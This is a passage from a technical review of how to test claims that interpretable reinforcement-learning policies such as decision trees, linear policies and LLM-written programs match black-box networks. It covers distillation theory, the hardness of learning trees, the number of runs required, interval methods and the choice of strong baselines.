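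The theorem is a good reason to weight the examples, but it gives little reason to expect parity from a particular tree. It does not show that ε is small. That depends on whether a policy of the chosen size can imitate this teacher, which is most of what a parity claim has to establish. The guarantee is also relative to the teacher, so it does not help if the teacher is poor. It requires a number of training rounds proportional to ℓ²T² log(1/δ), where ℓ is the largest weight. If one wrong action can forfeit all 200 points of a 200-step task, ℓ²T² is 1.6 billion. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds. As noted earlier, the theorem also assumes a convex loss, so it does not apply to decision trees.

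Dispoto and colleagues have a bound for their linear policies that needs no convexity, but it is very loose. It subtracts a penalty of

γ / (2(1 − γ)³) × (distance between the policies)²,

where the distance is the largest total difference in action probabilities in any state. With the common discount factor γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 495,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a discounted return above 100, so the bound becomes empty once the distance exceeds about 0.014. Two deterministic policies that disagree in a single state are already at a distance of 2. Dispoto and colleagues themselves note that a simpler class of policies may be unable to avoid some loss.

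### Why training can miss a good tree

A good small tree may exist but be very hard to find. *SPOT* (2025) explains that researchers cannot simply optimise a tree on a fixed set of states and actions, because changing the tree changes which states the agent reaches. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

The difficulty remains even with a teacher. Koch, Strassle and Tan proved in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) that finding the smallest tree for a function is NP-hard even if the learner can ask for the function's value at any point, as DAgger and VIPER can ask their teacher. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends this to finding a tree within a constant factor of the smallest size. These results concern the worst case, so VIPER can still find a three-node tree for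 cart pole.

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, studied how often direct training on the reward fails in practice. They used the method of *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, which changes the task so that ordinary reinforcement learning builds a tree. The agent sees only a lower and an upper bound on each quantity in the state. Extra actions test, for example, whether x is at most 1, and each result tightens a bound. An ordinary action changes the state and resets the bounds. A policy that depends only on the bounds is a decision tree, with tests as internal nodes and ordinary actions as leaves. A reward ζ for each test sets the trade-off between tree size and performance.

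Kohler and colleagues show that this amounts to controlling a system with a hidden state and no memory of past observations. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic policy for such a problem is NP-hard, even if all transitions and rewards are known. Learning algorithms face two further obstacles. The best policy without memory may choose actions at random, which is poorly suited to a readable tree. The value of an observation also depends on which hidden states tend to produce it, and that depends on the policy. Correcting the estimate for one observation can therefore make the estimates for all the others wrong.

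Their test task is a grid of four cells in which the agent earns 1 for every step it takes in the bottom right cell. An optimal tree needs only one test, which checks whether the agent is in the left column. If it is, the agent moves right, and otherwise it moves down. The researchers trained several algorithms 100 times at each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, the range in which this tree is optimal. The most common result was a tree with no test, which always makes the same move and reaches the bottom right cell from only two of the four cells.

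They then fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings, including 192 combinations for standard Q-learning, with ten runs of a million steps for each. Q-learning found the optimal one-question tree about 3% of the time. In the ordinary version of the task, where the agent could see the state, it found an optimal policy about 50% of the time. Variants that use the hidden state during training did better but were still unreliable. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Sarsa(λ), which passes credit for a reward back over many earlier steps, often finds good policies without memory. Kohler and colleagues included this technique in the settings they tried.

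Training did succeed on tasks where the next state is drawn at random whatever the agent does. Such a task reduces to classification, in which each state is a data point and each action a label. The policy cannot influence which states lie behind an observation, so the hidden-state problem becomes an ordinary one. On one such task, with four data points, the same algorithms consistently found the optimal tree. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023), an earlier paper by the three researchers, described the same contrast.

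*Iterative Bounding MDPs* found direct training and imitation about equally good on the 200-step cart pole, with decision trees of depth 2. In a replication, the best settings for direct training averaged 139 points with a variant of PPO and 53 with a variant of DQN, over 20 runs each. The best single trees scored 175 and 160, so direct training could find good trees, but the most common ones always took the same action and scored about 10. A typical tree from imitation scored 185, and the best scored 200.

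Imitation can also fail because of how the teacher breaks ties, even in the four-cell grid. Every action is equally good in the goal cell, so a teacher that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list usually goes left there. The teacher then uses three different actions in all, but a tree with one question has only two leaves and can copy only two of them. As a result, DAgger and VIPER often miss the optimal tree. When the teacher breaks ties at random, VIPER almost always finds it.

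Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on imitation, or on trees whose structure is fixed in advance so that training only fills in the tests and actions. Their experiments support avoiding one way of training trees directly. They did not test fixed-shape methods such as SYMPOL, so the failure rate from their four-cell grid does not carry over to those methods. A poor tree from direct training is weak evidence that no good tree exists. If direct training produces a good tree, readers need to know how many other runs did not.

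### Signs to look for

Parity is more plausible when the right action depends on only a few state features. The total number of features is the easiest sign to check, and each one gives a tree more to divide up, but the right action may not depend on all of them. Dispoto and colleagues distilled a trading agent that observed prices, volumes and times into a linear policy that effectively compared two features. It bought if the best offers to buy exceeded the best offers to sell in volume, and otherwise sold.

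Parity is less likely if the task needs memory and the transparent policy has none. Kaelbling (1996) describes a robot looking for a printer in a building where different places look alike to it. Even the best fixed rule from its current observation to an action takes infinitely many steps on average. A network that remembers earlier observations would do far better. Researchers can often avoid the problem by putting the relevant history into the features. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong decision tree the ball's velocity, which a single image does not show.

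Trees with a constant action in each leaf struggle with smooth control because they approximate a slope with steps. Suppose the right motor torque rises steadily from −1 to 1 with one measured angle. A tree needs 20 leaves to keep the error within 0.05. If the torque is the average of three such quantities, the tree needs 8,000 leaves, whereas a linear policy needs one equation. But continuous actions alone don't make parity implausible. Ringer and Tokic's trees, with at most 1,024 leaves, matched the teacher's score of 355 on a simulated swimmer but scored only 5,023 against its 8,898 on half-cheetah.

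For a small tree on cart pole, all three signs are favourable, and a modest experiment that shows parity within its margin should convince most readers. If someone reports that a 20-leaf tree makes the half-cheetah run as fast as a well-trained network does, the reader should first check whether the network performed well, then ask for many more runs.

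## How many training runs are needed and how to compute the intervals

The number of runs needed to support a parity claim depends on how much results vary between runs relative to the margin. It also depends on what counts as a separate run, which is easy to get wrong with distilled policies.

### Why ten thousand episodes of one tree count once

Chance enters a distilled tree's score at three levels. The teacher's training run could have gone better or worse. Fitting the student is also random, because DAgger and VIPER collect states by playing and VIPER draws a weighted sample from them. Finally, the episodes that measure the result start from random states. The score of student j of teacher i in episode k is then

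y_ijk = μ + a_i + b_ij + e_ijk,

where μ is the method's average over all possible runs, and a, b and e are the chance effects of the teacher, the student and the episode. If researchers train K teachers, fit J students to each and play E episodes with each student, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_teacher / K + σ²_student / (K × J) + σ²_episode / (K × J × E).

Only training more teachers reduces all three variance terms. Suppose that, as a percentage of the mean return, the standard deviation is 20% between teachers, 10% between students of the same teacher, and 50% between episodes.

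| Design | Episodes played | Standard error the data seem to show | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 teacher, 1 student, 10,000 episodes | 10,000 | 0.5% | 22.4% |
| 1 teacher, 10 students, 1,000 episodes each | 10,000 | 3.2% | 20.3% |
| 10 teachers, 1 student each, 100 episodes each | 1,000 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The first two designs look precise because they capture only the variation within one teacher, and one teacher is a single observation for a claim about the method. The third design uses a tenth of the episodes but is about three times as accurate, and its apparent error matches its actual error.

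*MLToolBench* (2026) has a design like the second one. It reports results for agents trained for machine-learning work with three random seeds, but every run began from the same partly trained model. The success rates had standard deviations of only 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points, and the paper states that these measure the variability of the last stage alone. A study that fits several trees to one teacher should likewise state that its standard deviation leaves out the variability from training the teacher.

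The shares of variation that come from training and from evaluation differ between tasks, and researchers can measure them. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained a network with memory and a network without it 30 times each on a small grid world, then played every finished network three more times on the same 64 maps. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between runs for the network with memory and 37% for the one without. Most of the variation therefore came from real differences between the trained networks, and tripling the evaluations only reduced the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point gap in success rate from 43 to 36.

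When each run was scored simply as having learned the task or not, about 76% of the variation in scores was evaluation noise, and replaying the same networks changed the result for 8 of 30 runs. Detecting a 10-point gap in the share of runs that passed would take 93 runs, compared with 11 for a 10-point gap in the success rate itself. Counting how many trees "solve" a task is therefore an inefficient way to test whether they match black-box policies.

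When training stops also matters. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) scored DQN networks at each of the last 20 checkpoints of training. A typical run's score had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points across these checkpoints, depending on the task and the version of DQN. The final checkpoint may therefore be a better or worse teacher for distillation than one from shortly before.

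### How few runs have misled researchers

The best-known warning against relying on a few training runs is *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018). Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer note that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five runs or fewer.

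Colas and colleagues deliberately compared DDPG, an older algorithm for continuous actions, with itself. They compared two sets of five runs of the same code on half-cheetah and still found a statistically significant difference, with a p-value of 0.031.

Their other example is more relevant to claims of parity. They compared two versions of DDPG with different exploration methods. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs would miss a true gap of this size about half the time. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant (p = 0.004). Treating the five-run result as parity would have meant missing a gap of about 30%.

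Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied the problem on a larger scale using Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which the agent may take only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see what an ordinary study would have reported. Researchers usually summarised this benchmark by the median score across games, which took 50 to 100 runs to estimate dependably. One algorithm's improvement over another was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but was with more.

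Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how reliable 95% bootstrap intervals are. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classical tasks, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies from these runs at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and task, and counted how often the intervals missed the true average. They concluded that researchers should not rely on such intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. Highly cited papers often used one, three or five runs, so reaching 100 would take at least 20 to 50 times the compute.

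Agarwal and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found bootstrap intervals adequate from about ten runs per game. But they tested an easier case, the interval for one algorithm's summary score over 26 games, which uses 260 scores at ten runs per game. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, and the number of runs this took varied from 10 to 100 depending on how they weighted the tasks. For the average score on a single game, Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were too few. This last figure is the most relevant to parity claims, since most of them compare two methods on one task or a handful.

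### Three intervals and how they fail

All three methods take one score per independent training run, so researchers should first average the scores of any students that share a teacher.

**The t interval.** For a difference between two methods this is the interval used earlier, D̂ ± c × SE. The critical value c depends on the degrees of freedom, which Welch's formula gives as

ν = (s_T²/n_T + s_B²/n_B)² / [ (s_T²/n_T)²/(n_T − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ].

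With five runs per method and equal standard deviations, the degrees of freedom ν are 8 and the critical value c for a 90% interval is 1.86, compared with 1.645 for very large samples. The larger value allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from so few runs.

The t interval assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, a DQN agent learning a small navigation task failed badly in about 5% of runs. Ten runs contain no such failure about 60% of the time. In those cases, a researcher sees ten good scores close together and computes a narrow interval around an average that is too high.

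**The percentile bootstrap.** This method replaces the bell-curve assumption with resampling:

1. Draw n_T scores at random from the transparent method's n_T scores, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the black-box method.
2. Subtract one average from the other.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times and sort the differences.
4. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a 90% interval.

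The bootstrap assumes that the sampled runs represent all the runs that could have occurred, but a handful of runs cannot. Colas and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of the same algorithm. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a false difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, while Welch's test was only slightly above 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

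Resampling too few training runs can make a non-inferiority test pass too often. Suppose a researcher has three teacher-student pairs and resamples the three differences in performance (student minus teacher). No resampled average can be lower than the lowest difference, so the student passes whenever all three are above −δ, where δ is the largest acceptable loss. If the true loss equals δ and each difference is equally likely to fall above or below −δ, all three fall above it in one experiment out of eight, but the test is supposed to pass such a student in only one out of twenty.

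**The stratified bootstrap.** For an average over several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs separately within each task:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as the study has for that task, with replacement.
2. Compute the summary score from all the drawn runs together.
3. Repeat many times (they used 50,000) and take the percentiles as before. To compare two methods, compute the summary for both each time and keep the difference.

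Pooling the tasks lets this method work with fewer runs per task, but Agarwal and colleagues still found the intervals too narrow with only three. The interval applies to the average across these tasks, not to any single one, and it doesn't account for uncertainty about performance on other tasks.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, uses a related method that suits distillation well. It resamples the training runs, then the test items within each chosen run. A distillation study could resample teachers, then the students of each teacher, then the episodes of each student. This keeps the nested structure of the data but does not add runs, and the paper acknowledges that its intervals are approximate with only three runs.

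Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test as the default, while Patterson and colleagues prefer the bootstrap unless a plot of the scores suggests that a t interval is safe. With fewer than 20 runs, the t interval is the better choice for a parity claim, because its errors are smaller and the bootstrap's errors tend to make parity easier to declare. Neither method can account for a failure that has not yet occurred in any run. Intervals that assume almost nothing about the scores needed as many as 1,000 runs in the navigation example to detect a difference that the bootstrap detected with 30.

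The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, gives narrower intervals because it discards extreme runs. On a single task, this can hide failures that a user needs to know about. For example, the interquartile mean may not change even if one tree in five is useless. Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every task they tried and argue that dropping these runs ignores the algorithm's shortcomings.

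Reporting failures separately, with their own interval, is safer. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* does this with Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. When all 50 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is 92.9% to 100%, which is still compatible with a failure rate of about one run in fourteen.

### How many runs a margin requires

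For a one-sided non-inferiority test at the 5% level, the number of runs per method is approximately

n = 2σ² (1.645 + 0.842)² / (δ + D)².

σ is the standard deviation between runs, and δ and D are again the margin and the true difference. The 1.645 is the critical value for large samples, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of success.

If two methods are truly equal and the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, five runs of each give a standard error of the difference of 20% × √(2/5) = 12.6% and a 90% interval of about ±24%. Such an experiment could rule out a 20% loss of return only if the tree happened to score higher than the network. Its chance of showing non-inferiority within a 10% margin is less than one in five. Raising that chance to 80% takes 2 × 20² × 6.18 / 10², or about 50 runs per method.

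| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method, 10% margin | Runs per method, 5% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the mean | 4 | 13 |
| 10% | 13 | 50 |
| 20% | 50 | 200 |
| 40% | 200 | 790 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed, and so does a true loss of half the margin. With a standard deviation of 20% and a margin of 10%, a non-inferiority test needs 50 runs if the methods perform equally but 200 if the tree is really 5% worse, because it then has to distinguish a 5% loss from a 10% one. If the methods perform equally, testing for equivalence instead with the same margin raises the number from 50 to about 70.

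A standard deviation of 20% is not a pessimistic assumption. In Colas and colleagues' larger half-cheetah experiment, the two versions of DDPG had standard deviations of 29% and 27% of their means. With that much variation, a 10% margin would require about 100 runs. Reveron-Fonseca's networks varied less, by 10% and 14%.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, makes the same calculation for improvements. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, showing a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, and showing one of 2 points takes 99. According to the guide, almost nobody does that many. A non-inferiority test needs about a fifth fewer runs for a margin of the same size because it is one-sided.

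The formula requires the standard deviation, which a small pilot study estimates badly. With five pilot runs from a bell-shaped distribution, the true value can plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it could be anywhere from a third of the calculated number to eight times that number. In one example from Colas and colleagues, a pilot that underestimated the standard deviation would have led researchers to use 7 runs when they needed 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

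### Pairing each student with its teacher

A good teacher tends to have good students. If the claim is that trees match the networks they came from, researchers can use this by subtracting each teacher's score from its own student's score. They then compute a t interval for the average of these differences:

D̄ ± c × s_D / √n,

where s_D is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of teachers. Variation that teacher and student share cancels out. If both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.75, a 10% margin requires about 14 teachers instead of 50.

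The saving depends on the correlation, so it shrinks when fitting succeeds with some teachers and fails with others. The tie-breaking problem described earlier could have this effect.

Giving two unrelated training methods the same random seeds is also called pairing, but it may achieve little. Reveron-Fonseca's two kinds of network shared their 30 seeds. Their scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the difference would have a standard deviation of about 12 points if the runs were independent. The published interval for the paired gap also implies about 12, which suggests that sharing seeds barely reduced the variation. Agarwal and colleagues ran a single algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found that the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because the order of calculations on graphics processors varies. Testing both policies from the same start states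 or on the same maps is more useful, because neither can then score higher by drawing easier ones.

### Testing several trees or several tasks

Researchers often compare trees of several sizes with the same network. If they test five sizes at the 5% level and report whichever passes, the risk of at least one false declaration can approach 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 1% for each test here. In the example with a 20% standard deviation and a 10% margin, this raises the requirement from 50 runs to about 80. In simulations by Jordan and colleagues, dividing by the number of algorithms left too many errors at small sample sizes, so they divided by the number of algorithms times the number of tasks.

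Because trees can be ordered by size, researchers can declare beforehand that they will test the largest tree first, move to the next largest only if it passes, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5% level, with no correction for multiple tests, and the result is the smallest tree that passed.

A claim of parity on every task needs no correction, as explained earlier, but it needs more runs. If a method truly matches the network on ten independent tasks and has an 80% chance of passing each one, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. In the same example, raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% takes about 107 runs per task instead of 50.

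### Current practice and what to do on a small budget

*Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a review from October, describes 5 to 20 runs as standard practice. *CIG* (2026), on exploration, uses five runs with interquartile means and stratified bootstrap intervals, and calls this the "community accepted way" to obtain statistically significant results. So Agarwal and colleagues' advice on computing intervals has spread further than Jordan and colleagues' advice on the number of runs. *XQCfD* (2026) uses ten runs and reports the 10th and 90th percentiles of the bootstrap, which give an 80% interval. This is about a fifth narrower than the 90% interval a non-inferiority test requires, so a reader who mistakes it for a 90% interval will conclude parity too readily.

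More runs are feasible when training takes little compute. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) uses 350 runs per condition on tasks small enough to store every value in a table, and 50 for neural networks. For the small tasks, it also calculates each finished policy's expected return exactly, which eliminates episode noise. Many of the tasks on which small trees do well, such as cart pole, also take little enough compute for hundreds of runs, so using only five to support a parity claim on them is hard to justify.

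Faster simulators make more training runs practical. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces safety tasks for simulated robots on which policies train up to 200 times faster than on comparable older ones. The team chose ten runs because their intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and only slowly afterwards. This is a poor rule for a parity study, because intervals always narrow more slowly as runs accumulate. The number of runs is sufficient only when the interval is narrow enough for the margin.

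Most groups can't do this many runs on tasks that need a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five full-length runs on each of about 50 Atari games would take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor, or about four days per run. At that rate, training 50 teachers for a single game would take 200 days.

Researchers who cannot train that many teachers can limit the claim to one tree and one network, which requires only more episodes. With five teachers, they can still publish the interval, even if it leaves parity undecided. Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish the score of every run. If ten groups each trained five teachers on the same task with the same settings and published their scores whatever the result, together they would have the 50 teachers that the example requires.

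If researchers add a few runs at a time and stop as soon as the interval clears the margin, each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. They can avoid this by fixing the number of checks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each one.

Jordan and colleagues suggest that researchers with a small budget study how a method works rather than how well it performs. They surveyed 144 empirical papers from a major 2022 conference and found that 131 compared the performance of methods, while only 51 included an experiment on how a method works. Such experiments can need less compute because the researcher can choose a small task where the expected effect is large. For example, Kohler and colleagues used a four-cell grid to show that a teacher's tie-breaking affects its students. That result cannot establish parity on half-cheetah, but it gives anyone planning that experiment a reason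 to check how the teachers break ties before training 50 of them.

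## Choosing a black-box baseline strong enough to matter

More training runs make a comparison more precise, but they cannot correct a poor choice of opponent. Suppose a well-trained network would earn 100 points on a task, a decision tree earns 75, and the researchers' own badly trained network earns 80. The tree's loss is 6% against their network, which is within a 10% margin, but 25% against the better one. If T is the tree's true mean return, B the baseline's and B* a strong network's, then

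T − B = (T − B*) + (B* − B).

If the black-box baseline scores lower than it should, the comparison overstates the tree's relative performance by the same number of points. Extra runs only narrow the interval around that wrong difference.

A weak network is a fair baseline for someone who already uses it and wants to replace it. Anyone else needs a comparison with the best black-box policy they could reasonably train.

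### Matching a teacher that always takes the same action

Qian and colleagues trained networks with DQN, PPO and A2C (an older relative of PPO) on two Atari games and the spacecraft-landing task. They then distilled each network into several kinds of readable policy. On Ms. Pac-Man, the A2C agent took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. On RoadRunner, it took action 4 in all 278,159. The trees distilled from these agents had a single leaf, and linear regression produced a constant. Any distilled policy can perfectly match a network that always takes the same action, and Qian and colleagues write that the A2C group for Ms. Pac-Man "carries no information".

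Their landing results are harder to interpret. Logistic regression, which produces a linear policy of the same form as the mountain-car one, earned 198.4% of the DQN teacher's return, while the decision tree earned 45.6%. Linear regression earned −1,471%, because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. The side engines are actions 1 and 3 and the main engine is action 2, so in a state halfway between "fire left" and "fire right", the policy fires the main engine.

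These percentages are consistent with very different teacher scores. SLM Lab's *Discrete Benchmark* lists older landing scores of 192 for DQN, 214 for PPO and 276 for SAC, and Guo and colleagues put random play at about −200. The table shows the scores the students would have with two possible teachers. The first teacher's score assumes that linear regression did no better than random play, and the second's assumes that logistic regression did as well as SAC.

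| Student | Share of teacher's return | Score if the teacher earned 13.6 | Score if the teacher earned 139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 198.4% | 27 | 276 |
| Decision tree | 45.6% | 6 | 63 |
| Linear regression | −1,471% | −200 | −2,045 |

With the first teacher, neither the tree nor logistic regression can land reliably, and their scores differ by only 21 points. With the second, logistic regression is an excellent policy. We can almost rule out a teacher as good as SLM Lab's DQN, because logistic regression would then have scored 381. Qian and colleagues call their DQN and A2C landing agents "weaker".

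A better measure is a scale like Andriushchenko and colleagues', with a strong network in place of an optimal policy:

normalised score = (return − random play) / (strong reference − random play).

With random play at −200 and SAC's return of 276 as the strong reference, logistic regression scores 0.48 in the first case and 1.00 in the second, while the tree scores 0.43 and 0.55. Researchers should also publish the raw returns so that readers can substitute a better reference when one appears.

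Another possible reason why Ringer and Tokic's landing tree outscored its teacher is that the teacher was poorly trained. The teacher scored only 149, which is low compared with the same reference scores.

Qian and colleagues' other results look closer to parity. On RoadRunner, trees kept 98.9% of the DQN teacher's return and 102.7% of the PPO teacher's. The trees imitated their teachers well, but whether they played well depends on how good the teachers were. The team's human study doesn't help answer that, because it tested whether people could follow one of the trees.

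### Five causes of a weak baseline and how to test for them

A black-box network may be undertrained if its training stops while it is still improving. In runs from 2026 that were limited to 300,000 steps, SLM Lab's PPO averaged 165 on the continuous-action landing task, short of the target of 200. Researchers can test for undertraining by training for twice as long and checking whether the return rises by more than a small part of the margin. They should also compare the network with random play and with the best single action repeated throughout. The second comparison would have shown that both A2C agents on the Atari games were weak baselines.

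Qian and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both trained their networks with the software library Stable-Baselines3. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, part of the library's documentation, warns users choosing settings for recent algorithms not to "expect the default ones to work in every environment" and recommends settings that others have already tuned.

The simulated swimmer shows how much one setting can matter. It is a creature made of three rods, rewarded for its forward speed at each of 1,000 steps. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) note that many papers reported returns of barely 100 for deep reinforcement learning, but over 300 for methods that search directly for good policy parameters. They traced the gap to the discount factor. At the usual value of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps ahead counts about 0.00004 times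 as much as an immediate one (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). The task measures speed at the creature's neck, so throwing the tail forward produces a quick burst of speed but leaves the creature stuck. Under such heavy discounting, that burst earns more reward than steady swimming. The networks had learned to maximise discounted reward, but researchers scored them on undiscounted return. With a discount factor of 0.9999, four standard algorithms passed 300.

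Raising the discount factor does not always help. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) measured each algorithm's lead over random play on tasks without episodes. On swimmer, raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.999 made the lead about eight times as large for SAC and for TD3, a similar algorithm, but cut it by 89% for the older DDPG. Across all the tasks, the higher value usually hurt performance. Testing a baseline for this weakness therefore means tuning the important settings on the task itself, or at least rerunning the baseline with published settings for that task.

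Researchers often tune their own method many times but run the baseline only once. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) shows that hyperparameters strongly affect final performance and that the best values can depend on the random seed used for tuning. It recommends using separate seeds for tuning and testing.

Tuning does not always require many runs. *hpo in rl*, a web page on tuning tools, reports that 16 runs were enough for almost every tool to improve PPO, even with 11 settings to choose. RL Baselines3 Zoo, a collection of training scripts and tuned settings, runs 500 trials by default. Either number is feasible on cart pole, but 16 full-length Atari runs would take 64 days on one graphics processor, at the four days per run estimated earlier.

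To test for unequal tuning, researchers can plot each method's best score against the number of configurations tried, counting each revision of a program as one configuration. If the baseline's curve is still rising where it stops, the baseline needs more tuning.

The transparent policy and the black-box baseline should receive the same information in the same form. If a decision tree reads the positions and speeds of objects while the network sees raw pixels, the network also has to learn to recognise the objects. Researchers can test whether this matters by training another network on the tree's inputs. If it outperforms the pixel network by more than the margin used to define parity, part of the apparent parity came from the inputs. Both policies should also be trained with the same rewards and, for claims about new conditions, in a similar variety of conditions.

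Prior knowledge is harder to match, because a language model was trained on text about many standard tasks, while a network starts from random weights. Researchers can test how much this matters by using newly invented tasks, or by removing the names and descriptions of the variables from the prompt. If the program's score falls sharply, much of its advantage came from the language model's prior knowledge.

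A baseline can be weak because its algorithm doesn't suit the task. In SLM Lab's older results, PPO scored 443 on the game Breakout, while an asynchronous version of SAC scored 3.5. On the landing task, SAC did best with 276, while two versions of A2C scored 25 and 68. Anyone who compared a tree only with SAC on Breakout, or only with A2C on the landing task, could easily claim parity with deep reinforcement learning. The remedy is to try several types of algorithm, select the best, and retrain it with fresh seeds for the final comparison.

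The right amount of training for the baseline depends on the claim. If researchers claim that their method learns from less experience, both methods should get the same number of steps, including the steps spent on tuning. If they claim that the finished policies perform equally well, they have no reason to stop training the baseline early when the simulator takes little compute to run.

### Two comparisons with programs written by language models

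Guo and colleagues compared their evolved program with PPO only on the landing task. PPO trained for a million steps with default settings. The longest program search used about 200 calls to a language model and about as many simulated steps as PPO. But the search could revise its program repeatedly, guided by failure statistics and hints about the task, whereas PPO had a single configuration.

PPO averaged 214 ± 27, the same as in SLM Lab's results, so the default settings probably did little to lower its score. The choice of PPO mattered more, since SAC had reached 276. The best program averaged 143.6, with no measure of spread. That is 67% of PPO's return. The program's lead over random play was 83% of PPO's lead and 72% of SAC's. All three figures fall below the 90% needed to match a baseline within a 10% margin.

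The claim that the program beats PPO therefore depends on its 70% success rate, compared with 60% for PPO, where success means a return of at least 200. The search scored each program on ten episodes. If both success rates also come from ten episodes, the program made only one more successful landing than PPO. A stronger network could easily reverse that difference.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, made a much broader comparison. In their PromptPO method, a language model reads descriptions of the observations and actions and the source code of the reward function, but no description of how actions change the state. It writes ten candidate policies in Python. The researchers run them all and give the best one back to the model with its scores, and the model comments on the result and writes ten more. On each task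 they compare the outcome with the best black-box algorithm they tried, and also plot returns on a scale where random play is 0 and that algorithm is 1.

PromptPO reportedly matched or beat the best algorithm on 15 of 19 tasks, with three seeds each. The strength of the baseline varied between groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Black-box algorithms | PromptPO's result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 randomly generated grid worlds | PPO, tuned over 81 configurations; QR-DQN, a variant of DQN, at default settings; variants of both for hard exploration | Matched on all 5, but neither side solved 2 of them |
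| 1 maze with a new layout | PPO, SAC and variants, with published settings | Matched |
| 6 MuJoCo tasks (simulated robots and mechanisms) | PPO, SAC and TD3, with published settings | Matched or better on 2, worse on 4 |
| 4 robot-arm tasks | SAC only, with published settings | Better on 1, matched on 3 |
| 3 simulations of insulin dosing, pandemic policy and traffic | PPO only, with published settings | Better on 2, matched on 1 |

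In the two unsolved grid worlds, the agent had to visit two particular cells before the goal gave its reward of 1,000. Neither the programs nor the networks learned this, so these matches are as uninformative as those with the single-action A2C agents. Seven more of the 15 successes were against only one algorithm. On the ten remaining tasks, PromptPO was compared with several algorithms and at least one side made progress. It matched or beat the best algorithm on six of them. On insulin dosing and traffic, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill limit their claim to the training budget they gave PPO, so longer training might close the gap.

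The four losses were on hopper, ant, half-cheetah and inverted pendulum. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill attribute them to the need for fine control of motor torques. These losses make the other results more credible, because the baselines on those four tasks were evidently strong enough to win. But with three seeds, equal averages are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their comparison "intentionally asymmetric". They want to know how far a language model's prior knowledge can replace experience of a task, and they argue that a practitioner is free to choose either method. This is a good defence if the question is which finished policy to use, because the source of a policy's knowledge makes no difference to its user. It does not justify claiming that programs in general can do what networks do, or that the method will work on tasks unlike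 anything in the model's training data. In an early trial on the maze's standard layout, the model reproduced the map from public documentation, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill designed a new layout. The defence also covers only prior knowledge and gives no reason to compare with a single algorithm.

### Linear policies and the deep methods of 2018

The best-known parity claim for simple policies comes from Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their policies are linear, with the weights in a table M. Their training method, augmented random search (ARS), works as follows:

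1. Set all weights to zero.
2. Draw several random directions δ in which to change the weights. For each, play one episode with M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number.
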